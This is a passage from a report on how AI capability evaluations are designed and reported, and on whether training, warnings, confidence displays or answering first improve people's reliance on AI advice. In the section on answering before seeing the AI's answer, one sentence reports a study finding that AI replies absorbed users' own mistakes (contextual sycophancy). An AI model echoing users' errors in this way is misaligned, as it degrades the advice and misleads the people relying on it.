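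The difficulty estimates come from earlier models and can go out of date. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that some questions seemed useless for comparing models because weaker models always got them wrong, yet were informative about stronger models. It advised against using such methods to understand variation in models' scores. The study predates current models, but the problem is likely to recur whenever new models are much better than those used to make the estimates.

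### Searching for weaknesses

An evaluator can look for tasks that a model fails instead of sampling tasks fairly. Lu, Hu and Clune automated this search in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). One model acts as a scientist and uses earlier tasks and results to invent new tasks for another model, which may be a copy of itself. The process generated thousands of tasks, which the researchers grouped into broader strengths and weaknesses. In surveys, people mostly agreed with the automatic scoring.

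*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches a model's results on an existing benchmark. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and a program arranges these skills in a tree, from broad to narrow. The program then looks for branches where the tested model does badly. This can reveal a weakness that an average score hides, but only if the benchmark has questions about it. A scientist model can invent questions that no benchmark contains, although it may share the tested model's blind spots.

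A search can prove that a weakness exists, and one clear failure is enough to refute a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake. But a search can't estimate how often users will meet the weakness, because it is designed to return to tasks that the model fails. Suppose a search puts 900 of its 1,000 questions into weak areas, where the model fails half the time, and the other 100 into areas where it fails 2 percent of the time. The failure rate in the search is about 45 percent. If weak areas make up only 1 percent of what people ask, the failure rate for users will be about 2.5 percent.

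In principle, an evaluator could correct for a search that favors some tasks by recording how likely it was to pick each task and giving less weight to the likelier ones. This works only if every task had some chance of being picked, and when a search invents its own tasks, the evaluator rarely knows how likely each one was to be picked.

Searches also find weaknesses that aren't real. If a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on each of 200 kinds of task, and an evaluator asks ten questions about each, the model will by chance score 60 percent or less on two or three of them. The evaluator should retest every apparent weakness with new questions before reporting it. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the model may have few weaknesses or the search may have been poor.

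Many ordinary benchmarks are built using a search of this kind. The specialists who wrote the *APEX-Agents* tasks could try them on leading models and revise them to make them harder. *JobBench* did nearly the opposite, keeping only tasks for which several agents' attempts had together met more than 90 percent of the grading criteria. Both choices are reasonable, since a benchmark needs to be difficult but possible. But neither set of tasks is a fair sample of the work in its occupations, so neither average score estimates success at ordinary work.

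### Variants of questions the model has passed

Evaluators can also check a correct answer by changing the names, numbers or pictures in the question and asking it again. If the model fails the new version, it may have memorised the original or relied on some detail that people wouldn't notice. Kelly and colleagues built this check into Humanity's First Exam, where it revealed many failures that the average score for single tries had hidden.

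This is one of the easiest checks to run, but testing only a few variants can easily miss a problem. If a model fails 20 percent of the variants, testing three at random will turn up a failure only about half the time. It takes 14 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

Variants of a task make an evaluator more confident about one narrow skill but not about neighbouring ones, so they shouldn't count as separate samples of a domain. One manufacturing project in *Agents' Last Exam* supplies 18 tasks that differ only in the part to be made. A model that passes all 18 has shown that it can handle different parts, but an evaluator still has little idea whether it can plan a production line.

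### Checking predictions about new domains

In a *transfer check*, an evaluator writes down a prediction of how a model will do in a domain where it hasn't been tested, then tests the model there. The gap between the prediction and the result shows how much error to allow for in similar predictions. Writing the prediction down first matters because people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result.

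On the first version of *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were almost tied, at 27.0, 26.6 and 25.7 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, compared with 8.3 for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. An evaluator who had seen only the first set of scores might have expected another near-tie, because both benchmarks consist of professional projects on a computer.

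A similar difference appeared among the next models. On the current version of *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 46.9 percent, Opus 5.5 scores 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.6 percent. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 then scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, and the other two scored about 21 percent each.

An evaluator who learned from the first error to allow for a 10-point gap would still have underestimated the second gap, which was about 20 points. But Fable scored about twice as high as its closest competitor in both cases, so an evaluator who noticed the ratio would have predicted well. Human graders who judge a project as a whole may reward something in Fable's work that automatic checks miss. For the first comparison, Snorkel AI warns that its runs may have used a weaker variant of Fable 5 than the published one. That could account for some of the difference.

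With enough checks, an evaluator can attach a margin of error to a new prediction. Suppose an evaluator has checked 19 predictions, and the worst was off by 18 points. If the next domain is no more unusual than the earlier ones, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its error will be the largest of the 20. So if the evaluator predicts a score of 70 percent, there is about a 95 percent chance that the actual score will be within 18 points of it. This holds even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution.

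It is better to draw the domains for these checks at random from a list, because someone who checks only predictions that seem safe will get a margin of error that is too narrow. Even then, evaluators can check only domains where they can grade the results, and past errors can be a poor guide when the training method changes.

### Evidence that better tests improve judgement

No study seems to have given evaluators results from different test designs and measured whether some designs led to smaller errors about untested skills. There is strong statistical support for using random sampling, stratified sampling and more domains to make estimates more accurate, but it doesn't cover what people conclude from those estimates. Transfer checks have similar support. Researchers have tested statistical formulas by using them to predict new results, but they don't seem to have tested the predictions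 of people who judge models in the same way.

The evidence for other methods is practical. Demand profiles like those in ADeLe helped a program predict models' success on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues found that training data chosen to address the weaknesses *EvalTree* identified improved a model more than data chosen in other ways. These results suggest that the methods capture something real about models, but a developer could use them without anyone's general opinion of a model becoming more accurate.

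A search for weaknesses could make some people's judgement worse. It tends to find strange failures on tasks that look easy, and the parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment lost much more trust in a chatbot after strange errors than after understandable ones. An official who sees a list of such failures without knowing how rare they are may go from overrating the model to underrating it.

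## Can reporting and training improve people's inferences?

People sometimes judge an AI more accurately when they know more about it, but most experiments have found small gains and several have found none. The experiments mostly test whether people accept the right answers on the task in front of them, and rarely test whether people can predict how a model will do on other tasks.

### Results by skill and by item

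Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, propose that researchers break results down by any feature that might affect them, instead of publishing only an overall score. They also propose publishing the result for every test item, with labels describing each one. In one of their examples, a system classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy, but it misclassified 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. In another, an AI outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had found.

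If evaluators publish results for each test item, readers can answer questions that the evaluators never considered. A law firm could pick out the items most like its own work, and researchers could calculate how strongly any two skills correlate across models. Evaluators could release the results and labels but keep the test questions private to keep developers from training on them.

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4 percent of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Evaluators now have more resources for full reporting. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper, comes with an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a template for evaluators to state how their total relates to the results for subgroups and which sources of uncertainty they left out. Artificial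 Analysis publishes the weights and item counts for its index, and Anthropic's September system card gives separate results for many skills. Even with this information, readers still have to guess how a model would perform on untested skills.

There is little evidence on how well people use such detail. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, using the tool was worth 45 cents if it succeeded nine times in ten and 25 cents if it succeeded half the time. But people who had seen five failures in ten attempts bid only 6 cents less than those who had seen one, which is less than a third of the 20-cent difference in value. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had seen only ten attempts and had to write their own instructions for the tool. But the small difference in bids also fits the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people update their beliefs too little.

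A breakdown of an AI's accuracy is useful only if people can tell which group their task belongs to. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked people to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs with an AI's help. Everyone first read a card saying that the AI was 78 percent accurate overall and listing its accuracy on several kinds of image. The AI was correct on 90 percent of images with more than five traffic lights and 62 percent of those with one to four. But participants couldn't use these figures without first finding the lights, which was the task itself. For groups they could recognise, such as daytime scenes or images without cars, the AI's accuracy was within 5 percentage points of its average. People who had the card and the AI's help scored 77.2 percent, no better than the 78.5 percent they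 scored alone.

### Measured, predicted or unknown

An evaluator could also label every skill as measured, predicted or unknown. A prediction would need a margin of error taken from earlier transfer checks. Without one, the evaluator would label the untested skill as unknown.

Suppose a hospital is considering a model for three tasks and receives this report (the figures are invented):

| Task | Status | Success rate | Share of planned use |
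|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising discharge letters | Measured on 300 letters | 94%, give or take 3 points | 50% |
| Summarising referral letters | Predicted | 75%, give or take 18 points | 30% |
| Reading photographed drug charts | Unknown | No estimate | 20% |

A manager who saw only the 94 percent might expect that success rate on all the planned work. With the full table, the manager can work out that the model might succeed at anywhere from 63 to 96 percent of it. If the hospital kept the drug charts away from the model, the worst case for the remaining work would be 78 percent. The manager can also see from the table that the drug charts are what to test next, since they account for most of the uncertainty.

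Developers would have a reason to state margins that are too narrow, but outsiders could check them. If a developer publishes 20 independent predictions with accurate 95 percent margins, about one result should fall outside its margin. Five or more would do so only about 0.3 percent of the time.

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers make better inferences from a report like this. The report would give them the evidence they need, but some might still guess at anything marked "unknown" based on their overall impression of the model.

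### Teaching people where a model fails

*Onboarding* means training people to use an AI before they rely on it. Mozannar and colleagues wrote a program that looks for groups of similar cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, for example as clear, uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, people try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, then read the group's description and see how well the AI does on that group.

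About 50 people in each condition judged 20 traffic-light images. Those who had the lessons scored 82.6 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for those who had only the card (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They also took about two seconds less per image. People given a simpler form of onboarding, which used groups found by an older method, scored 80.4 percent, too close to 82.6 to show that the new method found better groups.

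The same kind of onboarding lessons did not help people working with a language model. People answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, and scored 74.4 percent with the lessons and 75.0 percent without them. A third group had no lessons but saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question. They scored 69.8 percent and took about six seconds longer per question, though the lower score could be due to chance.

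One likely reason is that people can know a model will fail and still not know the answer. If a group makes up a share *s* of the questions, and people get a share *h* of it right alone while the AI gets a share *a* right, then ignoring the AI on that group raises the overall score by

$$s\,(h - a)$$

People answering alone got 53 percent of the MMLU questions right. If the AI got half the questions right in a weak group that made up a fifth of the test, perfect use of the lesson would add only 0.6 points, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

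Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore kept the same lessons but measured whether people could tell when to avoid the AI. Twenty people, mostly language-technology students and their friends, judged 20 questions before and after training. Eighteen improved, with a large average gain of 0.88 standard deviations. This is closer to a test of inference than the earlier experiments. But the study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

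Accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning, though each figure covers very few questions. Stringham and colleagues think that people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. A user who has learned that a model is bad at one kind of question still has to decide which questions are of that kind, and can get that wrong too.

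Teaching people how to use a model can't replace knowing which tasks it fails at. The consultants who received prompting advice did worst on the task that GPT-4 got wrong.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display marks the answers, or parts of answers, that an AI is less sure of. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a simple version that added a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when a simulated AI was uncertain. People did no better with this message than with an ordinary explanation of the AI's advice.

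Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a larger trial with GPT-4o and 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. One group saw advice with the less probable words highlighted in red or pink. On the logic questions, this group rejected bad advice 62 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people who saw plain advice. They also followed good advice less often, 52 percent of the time compared with 66 percent, though this difference could be due to chance.

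The wording of a confidence estimate may matter as much as the estimate itself. The literature review in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the phrasing. None of these displays helps when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as Bhatia's puzzle network did.

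### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of weighing each piece of advice. To interrupt this, they tried three *cognitive forcing* designs, which made people answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

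When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 27 percent with the forcing designs, compared with 49 percent for people without an AI. Forcing therefore undid only about half of the damage from bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best.

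Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent with forcing. The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice but seem to have made them less likely to use good advice.

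People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences were not statistically significant. The added time may matter more at work. A 30-second wait on each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes to the day. Someone who has to write a full report before seeing the AI's version loses most of the AI's benefit, so answering first is better suited to short judgements, such as a diagnosis.

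Having people answer before they see the AI's advice also leaves a lot of over-reliance. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' trial answered first, and those given plain advice still followed bad advice 56 percent of the time. Another group, who had to work out the recommended answer from hints, followed bad advice on the logic questions only 37 percent of the time but took significantly longer to read the advice.

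The interface should also hide the user's first answer from the model. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that people's mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, which made both the advice and people's final work worse. A lesson on AI and prompting reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Can warnings cause under-use?

A warning about a model's mistakes can make people reject more of its correct answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian high-school students solve eight mathematics puzzles with advice from GPT-4o. Half of the advice was wrong. Students who first read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it goes wrong ignored 37 percent of the correct advice, compared with 19 percent in the control group. They also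 accepted slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *G* be the fall in people's acceptance of bad advice, *L* the fall in their acceptance of good advice, and *q* the share of advice that is bad. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warning helps when

$$q > \frac{L}{L + G}$$

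| Measure | Bad advice accepted | Good advice accepted | Helps if the share of bad advice is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 81% → 63% | 71% |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues, logic) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | 44% |
| Hints instead of an answer (Bo and colleagues, logic) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% | 30% |
| Reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues, logic) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | 0% |

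These thresholds are rough, because many of the differences behind them are not statistically significant. But most of the thresholds are far above the error rate of a good model on ordinary questions. The trials also gave bad advice about half the time, which made warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. The objection is therefore serious for everyday use, but weaker where mistakes are very harmful. If accepting bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, highlighting helps once more than 7 percent of the advice is bad.

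The reminder to verify was the only measure in the table that seemed to improve both kinds of decision. It did not clearly improve both on the bean estimates, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed message that they see every day. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that in two image-classification experiments, urging people to distrust an AI tended to worsen their performance.

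Specific warnings may work better than general ones. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which a short text about an AI's weaker performance on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In their own study, students in the intervention group felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

Practice may also help more than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, most of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on checking prompts and answers. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve science problems, each of which came with an optional prompt. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 percent of the prompts that left out necessary information, compared with 67 percent in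 the control group. The difference for good prompts, 74 percent compared with 79 percent, was not reliable. The workshop pupils also asked more follow-up questions after using a poor prompt, and scored modestly higher. Whole classes attended the workshop or didn't, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study is still the best evidence here that training can make people more selective without much under-use.

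### When the map goes out of date

A list of one model's weaknesses may not apply to its successor. Stringham and colleagues compared models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires. They looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38 percent of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11 percent. If users had been warned about GPT-3.5's five weak skills, at least four of those warnings would have been too strong for GPT-4o.

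Evaluators can partly automate updating their beliefs about a model's weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common. Its descriptions scored about 3 to 4.5 out of 5 for how well they matched the known weak spots, depending on the model and test. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important, so a person should check the descriptions before teaching them to anyone. The method also can't find weaknesses that the test questions don't cover.

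Rechecking an old warning can take only a few questions. A model that still failed a third of the questions in a group would have only a 4 percent chance of answering eight new ones correctly, so eight correct answers are a good reason to drop the warning. Some warnings will still apply after a new release. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was relatively weak at software engineering, as GPT-6 Astra had been.

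The bigger problem may be that a better model's errors are harder to summarise. Someone who perfectly followed the one warning about GPT-4o would still encounter 89 percent of its errors. GPT-4o makes fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but a short list of weak subjects would do little to help people anticipate the errors it does make. Measures that don't depend on knowing where a particular model fails avoid this problem. The French workshop taught pupils to check whether an answer met their goal, and Dreyfuss and Raux reduced over-adoption by presenting an AI as a black box. However, the trials described here mostly used GPT-4o or older systems, so it is unclear how well such measures work with the models of late 2026.
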